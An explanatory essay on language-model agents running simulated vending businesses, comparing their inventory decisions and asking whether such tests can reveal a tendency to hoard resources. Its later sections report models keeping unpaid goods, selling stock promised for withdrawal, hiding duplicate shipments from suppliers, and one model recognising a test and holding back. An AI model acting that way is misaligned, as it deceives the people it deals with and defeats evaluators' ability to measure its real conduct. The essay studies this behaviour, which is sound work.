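GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its newsvendor orders are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes an ordering rule written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule projects how much usable stock will remain just before a new order arrives, then compares that amount with a target. Apart from its adjustment for uncertainty, the rule is the same as a policy inventory researchers already knew. A model that writes and follows such a rule doesn't need to guess an order near average demand.

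Longer tests put a model in charge of a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models ran a vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, for instance because the model forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule.

In the successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Grok 4.3 ended with $35. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best of these results.

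The daily fee in this test is $2 however much stock the model has, so it adds nothing to the cost of holding another unit. Holding stock is still costly because it ties up cash that could buy something faster-selling, and anything unsold at the end of the year is worth nothing, since only the bank balance counts.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) charges directly for storage. Language models run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Each unit in the warehouse costs 0.03 yuan a day, goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. The simulation does not include interest. The study compares five models with an ordering rule based on the newsvendor's critical ratio.

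| | Final assets, thousand yuan | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.60% |
| Ordering rule | 211 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.60% |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs, and no other model beat it in any run. GPT-6.1 Sol also kept the fullest shelves. Fuller machines attract more customers in this simulation, so displayed stock does more than prevent stockouts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least, but on an average day a quarter of its machines were empty. DeepSeek's shelves were nearly as full as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but it earned less than half as much. DeepSeek chose less suitable products and spent heavily on visits.

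In one run, Kimi K3 clearly failed to account for the cost of holding stock. Between days 136 and 169, the model placed the same order for 21 products six times. One of those products had no sales in that period, and 2,158 units of it were already in the warehouse when Kimi ordered 80 more. Rent on that product alone came to about 65 yuan a day, with no sales to offset it, so the model should not have ordered any more.

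Every run in *AutoVend* had the same storage fee, so the paper can't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol would hold less if storage cost more. Baek and colleagues varied the fee, but they tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which are older and weaker than today's leading models. Current models clearly manage stock more profitably than their predecessors, but it is less certain whether they also respond more accurately to a change in holding cost.

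### Goals and costs set by the experimenter

In all of these tests, someone else chose the model's goal. The prompt in *AutoVend* instructs the model to maximise net assets, lists every charge, and states that stocking more than a few units of a product on a shelf only adds to the rent. A charge of 0.03 yuan matters to the model only because it reduces those assets. The model might respond much more or less strongly to holding costs when pursuing another goal, including one of its own, than it does in these tests.

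Instructions can also limit the stock directly. When Anthropic had Claude run a real shop, the prompt included the storage capacity, about 30 of each product, and an instruction not to order much more than that. A modest stock in that shop could simply be the result of Claude following this instruction. Kimi's surplus isn't good evidence of hoarding either, because repeating an old order without checking the warehouse looks more like carelessness, and no one has identified a purpose for the extra units.

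Petersson points out that *Vending-Bench* also measures the ability to acquire capital, which an AI system would need in many dangerous scenarios. Ability is different from inclination, but some of the models' conduct provides a little evidence about inclination too. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Nobody had told the models to do this, so it is better evidence about their inclination to accumulate than the size of their orders. Still, all of it helped raise the bank balance, which was their assigned goal.

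Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes Andon Labs giving the vending business to Claude Fable 5.2. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it treated this as a possible trap. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th. Anyone who looked only at its stock might have concluded that it was very sensitive to holding costs. A model could conceal a tendency to hoard by holding back in the same way.

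A test of hoarding would need a task in which extra resources are useless. Suppose an agent needs 10 units to finish a job, can keep up to 100, and gets no reward for keeping any. If it regularly kept 60, and kept fewer when keeping each unit meant giving up something it cared about, that would suggest a motive of its own for keeping them. The experimenter would first have to find out what the agent cares about, and the agent would have to believe the situation was real.
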